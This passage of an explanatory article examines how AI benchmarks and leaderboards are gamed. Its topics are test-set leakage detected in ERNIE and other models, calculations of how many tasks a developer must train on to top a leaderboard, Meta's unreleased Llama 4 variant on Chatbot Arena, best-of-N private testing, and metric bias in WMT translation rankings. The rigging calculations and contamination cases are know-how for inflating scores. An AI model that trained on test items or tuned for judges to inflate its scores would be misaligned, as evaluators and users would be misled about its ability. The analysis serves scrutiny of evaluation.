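Three benchmarks, including the mathematics test MATH-500, had no complete matches from any model.

Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the scores, calling the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. MiMo fell from 80.0 to 75.0. Hy3-preview lost 1.3 points, ending at 78.6, and DeepSeek lost 1.5, ending at 76.5.

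The Anti-Hack score is a very harsh measure because it gives no credit for problems with a detected leak, even though a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE scored 17.2% on GSM8K by this measure, but only 19.9% of the items had no detected leak. It therefore solved about 86% of those items, slightly more than the other three models' overall scores of 72% to 85%. The same calculation for all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84, which would still put it first.

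That figure is probably too generous, since ERNIE may have memorised items that the experiment missed. Its true standing lies somewhere between the two. Inflation is clearest on GPQA, where ERNIE scored 59% overall, but about 76% on the leaked questions and 50% on the rest. Its three rivals scored between 48% and 51%. ERNIE's lead on this benchmark seems to come from the questions it had memorised, though those may also have been easier.

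The method can also produce false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often work out the other. All four models matched 13% to 14% of its items, and Qin and colleagues warn against reading this as leakage. They still marked the matches wrong in the Anti-Hack scores, and this accounts for about a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3-preview lost.

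Missed leaks are a bigger problem. A model may have memorised an item without writing it out during the test, and on MMLU each run ended after 256 tokens, enough for only a few questions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no matches does not prove the training data was clean. The method also needs a base model that testers can leave to generate text freely, and the developers of the leading commercial models rarely provide one.

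Signs of training on the test are less direct for models that work as agents. Qin and colleagues had Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, and used another model to search its output for rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. They found possible cases in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi-K3. In one task, the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a melody, and it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, although the task did not mention them. Standard vocal ranges are in music textbooks, so this is weaker evidence than a model reciting a test question with its answer.

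The researchers also repeated an experiment in which small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks lowered Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. As with the GSM1k comparison, the models may have overfitted to the original tasks, or the changes may have made some tasks harder.

### How many tasks it takes to reach first place

Because detection is so uncertain, a developer may be able to train on tests without being caught. Many leaderboards combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and how much the developer could gain depends on how they combine them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats such a leaderboard as an election in which the models are candidates and each task is a voter that ranks them. Training a model on a task's test items is then like bribing a voter to put that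 candidate first. The researchers calculated the minimum number of tasks that a developer would have to train on for a given model to win.

They compared four rules. The mean averages a model's scores over all tasks, and the median takes the middle score. The mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. Under pairwise majority, the winner is a model that matches or beats each rival on at least half of the tasks.

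If a leaderboard ranks models by their mean score over n tasks, a model that is d points behind the leader needs n × d more points in total to catch up. The quickest way for its developer to gain them is to train on the tasks where the model has the most room to improve. For example, if the leader averages 80% on ten tasks and another model averages 70%, the second model needs 100 more points. If it scores only 40% on each of two hard tasks, memorising those two can add as much as 120 points, enough to overtake the leader.

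Now suppose there are 100 models and this one ranks 20th on every task, while the leader ranks third. Under the mean win rate, it is 17 points behind on each task, or 170 in total. If the model memorises a task, it rises from 20th to first and gains 19 points, while the leader drops one place and loses 1. Each memorised task therefore narrows the gap by only 20 points, however low the original score was, so the developer has to train on nine of the ten tasks to overtake the leader.

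Gordienko and colleagues made the full calculation for two real leaderboards. One covered 22 models on MMLU, with each subject as a separate task, and the other 4,507 models on a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number of tasks required for the median model:

| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
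| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A model that is already close to the top needs to train on fewer subjects to take first place. When models are ranked by the mean on MMLU, training on at most five subjects would be enough for three of the 22 models (14%). One of those three must be the existing leader, which needs no such training, so two rivals could take first place by training on five subjects or fewer. Under the mean win rate and pairwise majority, only the leader (5%) is within that limit.

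The researchers also prove that finding the minimum set of tasks under the mean win rate is computationally hard in the worst case. That hardness gives little practical protection, because ordinary software found exact answers for both leaderboards.

These counts assume that training on a task raises its score to 100% and leaves all other scores unchanged. Real leaks may help less. ERNIE still got about a quarter of its leaked GPQA questions wrong, and training on test data can make a model worse at other tasks. A developer would therefore probably have to train on more tasks than the table shows, which would also raise the risk of detection.

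Adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders under mean win rate, a weakness Hardt sees in combined rankings. HELM, the Stanford project whose MMLU results Gordienko and colleagues used, originally ranked models by mean win rate. In 2025 it used the mean score for a new leaderboard, partly because of this weakness and partly because small differences in scores could have a large effect on win rates. Under pairwise majority, the comparison between any two models doesn't depend on the others, but the results can form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Neither of the two leaderboards had such a cycle at the top.

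## Choosing which model to show: Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. University researchers launched the site in 2023, and it later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Developers can't know exactly what visitors will ask next, but they can test many versions of a model on the site and choose which one to show the public.

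### From votes to scores

If Arena ranked models by the share of votes they won, a model that mostly faced weak opponents would look better than it was. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a strength, βᵢ, and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

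Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. For display, Arena multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. On this scale, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, the formula for two scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

The Chinese technology news site ITHome (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the overall table with 1525 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507. An 18-point lead implies a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)) ≈ 0.526, so voters who choose between the two should prefer Gemini's answer about 53 times in 100. A 100-point lead implies a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead implies 91%.

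The method also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C about 69% of the time. This only works if visitors keep making the same kinds of requests, or if all the models stay in the Arena as the requests change.

Scores based on few votes are imprecise. For a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error of β is about 2/√n, so the score's standard error is about 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. For Gemini's 4,892 votes, the formula gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points, close to the ±9 in the October table.

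### Llama 4's two rankings

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the Arena leaderboard in second place. Meta had submitted what it called an "experimental chat version" rather than the version it released for download. The Decoder (2025) reports that several testers found that the model performed very differently on other platforms. Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

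Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the requests and answers. The model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement of 8 April, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta had partly disclosed the difference, since the model's full name on Arena ended in "Experimental". But a reader who saw Llama 4 in second place would naturally have assumed they could download that model.

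Some people also accused Meta of training on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality to services still adjusting their set-ups for the new models.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, discussed the affair with Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times in January 2026. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as admitting that the "results were fudged a little bit". The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This does not contradict Al-Dahle, because a developer can pick the best version for each test without training on any of the tests. LeCun was a senior insider, but he had also said that he had done almost no work on Meta's language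 models since the first Llama, so his remark is weak evidence about the details.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Soon after the release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found another 16 private variants from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

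Arena did not publish these tests, so the researchers collected about 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Asking this invalidated the votes, so the collection did not affect the scores. A model can be wrong about its maker, so the counts are approximate. Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

Singh and colleagues see signs that companies were already testing several versions at once in November 2024, when the lead changed hands quickly. A Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th, and another Gemini model on the 21st. They consider it unlikely that one company would reach the top twice in a week without such testing. The evidence is circumstantial, since a company could also have had two models ready in sequence.

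The gain from best-of-N selection follows from simple probability. If F(x) is the chance that one variant scores below x, the chance that all N independent variants do is F(x)^N, which is smaller. The best score is therefore higher on average than a single score, by

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

This is the winner's curse within one company, which hides the other N − 1 scores. The formula shows a gain but not its size, which depends on how much the variants' scores vary.

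The researchers' estimates of the gain are inconsistent. In a revised version of the paper, they simulated votes for variants with an average score of 1200 and found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same version still gives a gain of about 100 points from testing only ten. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the variants, and the 100-point gain implies about 65. The revised simulation is the better guide, but its result depends on how different the researchers assumed the variants to be.

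They also ran two small tests on the real Arena. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time.

In the second test, they submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere considered both strong candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Assuming the published margins are 95% intervals, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points, so one pair of models is weak evidence of how much variants usually differ.

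### Training on Arena's data

Private testing also gives developers data, because a company that runs its own model receives every request Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Visitors' requests often repeat. Among 197,217 single-turn requests that Cohere had received from Arena, an average of about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the requests in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

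The researchers tested how useful such data is by training three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and had an OpenAI model judge the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
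|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, but accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit was specific to Arena-style requests, but MMLU is a poor test of that conclusion because a model can become better at conversation without knowing more facts. Having people judge responses to new requests from outside Arena would have been a better test.

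### Arena's reply

LMArena rejected several of these claims, including the simulated gain, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution, so the spread the researchers chose determined the size of the gain. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each.

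A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. The standard error after 3,000 votes is about 6.3 points, and the highest of 50 independent errors averages 2.25 standard errors above zero, or 14 points. For 27 identical variants, the gain would be about 13 points. A 13-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%.

Arena also pointed out that fresh votes reduce this error. If the chosen variant's score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes and the variant then collects 27,000 more, its score will be only about 1.3 points too high, because the new votes weren't used to choose it. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, adds that choosing a variant that is truly better should not count as bias, since part of a benchmark's purpose is to help people find the best model.

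The organisers also responded to the other findings. They said the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not contradict each other. ArenaHard uses an automatic judge on a fixed set of 500 requests, so a higher win rate there does not show that human voters on Arena would respond the same way. Any developer could test private variants as long as Arena had the capacity, and the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Arena had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

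Another disagreement was mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to the claim that open-source models had received only 8.8% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that people can download but whose developers keep other parts private. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues responded to some of the criticism. The paper simulates individual votes, fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, and gives the margins of error for the identical copies. But they did not withdraw their main claim, and repeated in slides for NeurIPS that hiding scores lets developers skew the leaderboard, even with identical models. They also repeated that ArenaHard correlates highly with Arena.

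The 98.6% correlation reported in the paper shows that ArenaHard and Arena rank existing models in nearly the same order, but it does not fully answer Arena's objection. A model trained to do well on Arena data might still do better with the automatic judge than with human voters. If the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% carried over fully to human votes, it would mean a gain of about 200 Arena points, which would be extraordinary for a change in the training mix alone.

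### Lucky variants and pleasing variants

Most of the disagreement comes from treating two effects as one. A variant can score highest because it had lucky votes or because voters really prefer its answers. If A is the variance in how much voters truly like the variants and E is the variance of the chance errors, both normally distributed, the expected gain from picking the best of N is

c × √(A + E)

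where c is about 1.87 for 20 variants. Luck accounts for a share E/(A + E) of the gain, and true appeal to voters for the rest. The following figures are for 20 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Standard deviation of true appeal (points) | Total gain | Part due to true appeal | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 26 | 50 | 47 | 3 |

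The first row is essentially Arena's simulation, and the last is close to Singh and colleagues' revised simulation. The two simulations barely conflict because they measure different things. If variants really differ as much as in the last row, nearly all of the 50 points would remain after a million new votes.

The evidence supports Arena's account of luck. The gain from luck is small, temporary and easy to calculate, and the experiment with identical copies is consistent with this. The gain can still affect which model ranks first when the leaders are a few points apart.

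Researchers have less evidence on how much variants truly differ. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B suggest that a developer can have two seemingly equal candidates that voters rate quite differently. Singh and colleagues also simulated two competing companies. The company whose models were weaker on average tested several and overtook the stronger company, which submitted only one. Voters may really prefer the winning model to the rival's single entry, but the rival may have had a better model that it never tested.

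Arena is right that finding the variant people like best can be useful. But votes are only a proxy for quality, and choosing among more variants selects more strongly for whatever pleases voters, including features that don't make an answer more accurate or useful. Arena's defence that testing helps people find the best model also only holds if they get the winning variant. Meta had not released the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, so new votes for it would only have measured the appeal of an unreleased model.

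### Adjusting for style

Arena can partly separate an answer's content from its presentation through a method called style control. It adds measurable features, such as length and formatting, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ × (sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here s describes the style of each answer, and γ is the effect of style, which the software estimates from the votes along with the models' strengths. Suppose that between two equally strong models, the longer answer wins 55% of the time. A model that always writes the longer answer would then lose about 35 points under style control.

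With style control, the experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd without style control, so length and formatting alone probably do not explain the difference between the two. The experimental version may also have been better in other ways, or it may have had a friendly or flattering tone that the adjustment missed, since tone is harder to measure than headings.

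The adjustment can also remove too much. Longer answers sometimes win because they contain more useful information, and γ then includes part of that benefit. The style-controlled ranking is a helpful second ranking, but neither measures only quality.

### How close the leaders are

The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM needed to delete only two of 57,477 Arena votes to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the original leader had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. A strong AI judge rated both choices as unusual.

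The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, then recalculated the scores without them. Removing two random votes would almost certainly have made no difference. A vote has more influence the further its result is from what the scores predicted. For a model with 3,000 votes, deleting a loss that had only a 10% chance raises its score by about 0.2 points. The leader changed after two such deletions, which suggests that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied.

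The same weakness appeared on other platforms. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes was enough to change the leader on an Arena leaderboard for models that handle images, as was removing 61 of 24,469 on one for web search. On MT-bench, 92 of 3,355 had to be removed. The researchers attribute its greater stability to its 80 carefully written conversations and expert judges. In basketball, deleting 17 of 109,892 games from the NBA's historical records changed the top-ranked team.

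The margins of error already warn readers about near-ties. These are some of the results for 12–18 October 2026, as listed by ITHome:

| Leaderboard | Rank | Model | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1525 | 1516–1534 | 4,892 |
| Overall | 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1507 | 1499–1515 | 6,272 |
| Overall | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1504 | 1501–1507 | 79,415 |
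| Overall | 4 | Claude Fable 5 (high) | 1504 | 1500–1508 | 40,026 |
| Overall | 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1501 | 1497–1505 | 65,192 |
| Overall | 6 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1501 | 1495–1507 | 13,063 |
| Coding | 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1562 | 1545–1579 | 1,233 |
| Coding | 2 | Claude Fable 5 (high) | 1551 | 1544–1558 | 10,404 |
| Coding | 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 1545 | 1525–1565 | 911 |
| Coding | 10 | Kimi K3 (max) | 1540 | 1533–1547 | 7,775 |

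In the overall table, Gemini's interval ends one point above Claude Opus 5.5's, and the intervals of the next five models all overlap. In coding, the interval of every model in the top ten overlaps with the leader's, and a lucky gain of 13 points would lift a model from tenth place to second.

Two models may differ in quality even when their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals for Gemini and Kimi in coding overlap slightly, but the 22-point gap between them would be significant in a single test chosen in advance (p ≈ 0.02). However, a reader who picks one gap from a table of dozens of models has in effect made many comparisons, so it is reasonable not to treat this gap as a clear lead. Even a clear lead in one task may not extend to others. Gemini 4 Argon ranked ninth in building websites, 135 points behind the leader.

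### Arena's rules since 2025

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena announced that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. The policy in LMArena (2025), updated in September, is broader. It covers any model that a developer tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants, and keeps the score "preliminary" until there are enough new votes.

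Arena also agreed to list the models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort a ranking when visitors' requests change. The share of requests in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through such a change altered the final order, because its old results still counted but it got no new ones.

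The September policy still lets developers test multiple variants and receive the results privately. The public leaderboard lists only publicly available models, so the scores of rejected variants stay hidden. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena's preliminary label addresses luck well, but not selection for voter appeal. Publishing the number of variants next to each score would be a modest further step that would show readers how much choice a developer had without revealing any unreleased model.

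Arena now has a commercial interest in such testing because it sells evaluation services to businesses, developers and the AI laboratories whose models it ranks. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported annualized revenue of $100 million and a total of more than 82 million votes. Clear rules about private results are more important because of this commercial interest, though it is not evidence that paying customers receive better ranks.

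Developers can now also select variants without waiting for voters. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) reports that the company launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026. AutoEval ranks models using reward models trained on millions of user preferences. Arena suggests using it to shortlist models from a large pool before a full live test.

Shortlisting variants with a reward model before a live test could make the final scores less dependent on luck, because the live votes would be independent of the automatic scores used for the shortlist. But a developer could also screen far more variants for what voters are likely to prefer. Some would rank highly because of the reward model's mistakes, which live votes could reveal. The live test would not detect a style that raised both automatic scores and human votes without improving the answers.

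## Optimising the metric that does the ranking: the WMT machine translation contests

Translation developers were using automatic substitutes for human judges years before Arena offered one for chatbots. Their main contest is part of WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that began as a workshop in 2006. In WMT's general translation task, entrants translate the same newly collected texts, and the organisers add translations from well-known language models and online services. The organisers first publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics, then replace it a few months later with the official ranking, which is based on human judgement.

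Both rankings cover the same translations, so WMT is a good place to see what happens when developers optimise the metric that ranks them.

### Metrics that predict human ratings

BLEU, the traditional automatic metric, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a professional translation, called the reference. If the reference reads "He postponed the meeting", BLEU gives limited credit to "He put off the meeting".

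Developers make a learned metric by training a neural network on translations that people have rated, so that it can predict the rating of a new one. Two widely used examples are COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, and MetricX, from Google. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* reports that learned metrics such as COMET agree with human judgements better than word-overlap metrics do.

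Some learned metrics, such as Unbabel's CometKiwi, score a translation against the source text alone, an approach called quality estimation. Contest entrants have the source texts but not the reference translations, so they can run such a metric on their own translations before submitting them. In 2024, WMT limited each team to seven submissions per test set. This limit makes it harder to learn about a test set from its scores, as in the attacks on Kaggle-style leaderboards, but it hardly affects a developer who has a copy of the metric.

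Using the metric this way was within the rules. Even the most restricted track of the 2024 contest allowed any publicly available metric that earlier WMT contests had evaluated.

### Choosing among candidate translations

A language model can produce many translations of the same sentence, and a metric can help choose one. Suppose a system has to translate the German sentence "Er hat das Treffen verschoben", which means that he postponed the meeting. It produces three candidates, with these invented scores:

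| Candidate | Estimated quality | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: He postponed the meeting | 84 | – | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B: He put off the meeting | 82 | 90 | – | 60 | 75 |
| C: He cancelled the meeting | 86 | 70 | 60 | – | 65 |

The simpler technique, re-ranking, picks the candidate with the highest estimated quality. Here that is C, which is fluent but wrong.

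Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead treats the other candidates as if they were references. With N candidates, each candidate h gets the score

score(h) = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ u(h, h′)

where u(h, h′) is the metric's score for h when h′ is the reference, and the sum runs over all the other candidates. A's score is (90 + 70)/2 = 80, so the system picks A. The name comes from statistics, where risk means expected loss. The candidates represent the range of translations that might be right, and the system picks the one that should lose least on average.

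The method works like a vote, so it protects against one odd candidate but not against a mistake that most candidates share. If two of the three had contained "cancelled", they would have raised each other's scores. The method also takes more computation than re-ranking, since 100 candidates require 9,900 comparisons but only 100 quality estimates.

These techniques can improve translation quality as well as scores. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* reports that human raters preferred translations chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEURT, another learned metric, to the output of a standard search for the most probable sentence. But the metric that chose the translations will usually overstate the improvement.

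### Metric bias

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) call this overstatement "metric bias". They compared metric scores with human ratings for translations that a system had selected using a metric. Scores rose most on the metric used for the selection, and human raters did not confirm the full gain. Learned metrics not used for the selection also overstated the quality.

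The result for other metrics is more troubling, because a developer might use a second learned metric as an independent check. Learned metrics imitate human ratings in similar ways, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Kovacs and colleagues also found that using several metrics together to choose the translation was a partial remedy, as human raters judged the results better than when a single metric was used.

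A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how both findings can arise. Suppose a system has 100 candidates for each sentence, whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each metric's error also has a standard deviation of 3, and the errors of any two metrics have a correlation of 0.5. If everything is normally distributed, choosing the top candidate gives these average gains over a random one:

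| Who chooses | Gain on metric A | Gain on metric C, not used | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Average of metrics A and B | 10.0 | 8.5 | 5.7 |

When the choice is based on A alone, half of the gain in A's score is error. C also overstates the gain because it shares some of A's errors. Averaging A and B cancels part of the error they don't share, so the true gain rises a little and the share of error in A's gain falls to 43%. C still overstates the gain, so combining metrics improves the choice but does not make a third metric a reliable measure of the result.

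### The 2024 rankings

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, told participants that human evaluation was superior to the automatic ranking and would supersede it. The automatic ranking, AutoRank, averaged MetricX and CometKiwi after rescaling each so that the best system scored 1. Tower70B, entered by CometKiwi's developer Unbabel, scored 1.0 in all 11 language pairs, so it was first or nearly first on both metrics every time.

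The human results appeared in Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For nine language pairs, raters marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For the other two, they used a more detailed error count in which 0 is perfect. The table gives Tower70B's place among the machine systems, leaving out the human translations that the raters also scored:

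| Language pair | Tower70B's human score | Highest machine score | Tower70B's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.2 | 93.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3rd of 11 |
| English to Czech | 91.6 | 91.6 (Tower70B) | 1st of 15 |
| English to Spanish | 88.9 | 93.4 (Dubformer) | 5th of 13 |
| English to Hindi | 90.5 | 91.3 (TranssionMT) | 2nd of 10 |
| English to Icelandic | 80.2 | 84.3 (Dubformer) | 3rd of 10 |
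| English to Japanese | 89.7 | 91.1 (Online-B) | joint 6th of 12 |
| English to Russian | 88.1 | 89.1 (Dubformer) | 3rd of 13 |
| English to Ukrainian | 89.8 | 90.5 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2nd of 10 |
| English to Chinese | 89.6 | 89.6 (GPT-4, tied) | joint 1st of 12 |
| English to German | −1.9 | −1.6 (GPT-4) | joint 3rd of 17 |
| Japanese to Chinese | −1.9 | −1.4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 4th of 14 |

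The organisers rated Tower70B the best of the participants' entries, but it had the highest human score outright in only one of the 11 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues think the likely reason is that Tower70B used minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET, and their own ranking used a metric from the same family. Tower70B's lead on Google's MetricX does not rule out this explanation, since choosing translations with one learned metric also tends to raise scores on others.

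CUNI-GA, a less prominent entry from Charles University in Prague, moved further between the automatic and human rankings. For English to Czech, AutoRank placed it fourth among the 15 machine systems that people later judged, while the human raters placed it 12th. "GA" stands for genetic algorithm. In the team's 2023 version, the algorithm recombined pieces of candidate translations and kept the combinations that scored best on a mix of metrics, including COMET. Some of those candidates came from the university's CUNI-DocTransformer. AutoRank placed that system 14th in 2024, but human raters scored it higher than CUNI-GA, at 84.3 against 82.1.

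If the 2024 entry worked the same way, its search may have raised the metric scores while making the translations worse. Another possible cause is that CUNI-GA lost context that mattered to the raters, because it worked sentence by sentence while CUNI-DocTransformer translated whole paragraphs.

Metrics also misrank systems that nobody has optimised for them, so a difference between a system's automatic and human ranks does not always indicate metric bias. For English to Chinese, GPT-4 was sixth under AutoRank but at the top of the human ranking. The organisers had given it only the texts and three example translations.

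### Significance clusters

WMT groups systems into clusters because many human scores are too close to separate. The organisers compare two systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They subtract one system's human score from the other's on each passage and rank the differences by size, ignoring the sign, so that larger differences count for more. The result is significant if one system's wins outweigh the other's by more than chance would normally produce.

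In 2024, about half of the passages came from social media posts, so the organisers tested each type of text separately and combined the results:

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₖ) / √k

Here k is the number of text types and each Z measures how strongly one type favours the first system. If four types each give Z = 1, no single result is significant, but the combined Z of 2 is.

Each entry also gets a range of ranks. The best rank in the range is one more than the number of entries that significantly beat that entry, and the worst is the total number of entries minus the number it significantly beats. For English to Japanese, Tower70B lost to six of the 12 other entries, including the human translation, and beat the other six, so its range was 7 to 7.

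A new cluster begins only where every entry above significantly beats every entry below, so a single unclear comparison can keep a long list of entries together. Kocmi and colleagues count a system as winning if it is in the first cluster, ignoring human translations. This is a much weaker standard than being the best. Tower70B won eight language pairs under this rule, including English to Japanese, where half of the other entries had beaten it.

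Systems with the same average score can also end up in different clusters. GPT-4 and Tower70B both averaged 89.6 for English to Chinese, but GPT-4 was alone in the top cluster because the test compares the systems passage by passage.

These tests are useful for human ratings, which played no part in choosing the translations, but much less informative for a metric used to choose them. Suppose re-ranking raises a metric's score by an average of 2 points over 1,000 passages, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is about 0.32 points, so the gain is more than six standard errors. This is very strong evidence that the new translations score higher on the metric, but re-ranking was designed to raise that score. The result could be just as significant if readers saw no improvement.

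### Language models as judges in 2025

The organisers broadened AutoRank the following year. For most language pairs it combined three scores from the learned metrics MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi with two from language models prompted to act as judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) still warned that the rankings "may exhibit a bias toward systems that employ re-ranking techniques". It noted that scores from different learned metrics are often highly correlated, and that some participants had used the language-model judging method directly as a reward for their own systems.

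The results for English to Egyptian Arabic suggest why that warning was needed. A higher score is better in every column except the first:

| System | AutoRank place | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Algharb | 3 | 0.645 | 0.328 | −6.5 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| Yolu | 7 | 0.658 | 0.323 | −6.6 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
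| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 |

If the ranking used only the two language-model judges, weighted equally, Gemini would move from eighth place to first and Shy-hunyuan-MT from first to eighth. Three of the five scores came from learned metrics, so those metrics largely determined the order.

Optimising for learned metrics would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that any system did so. The judges may be biased, and GPT-4.1 was scoring its own translations as well as its rivals'. Still, the disagreement can be very large. For English to Czech, the Laniqo entry came second on XCOMET, but GPT-4.1 scored at least 29 systems above it, so at least one of the two must be badly wrong about Laniqo.

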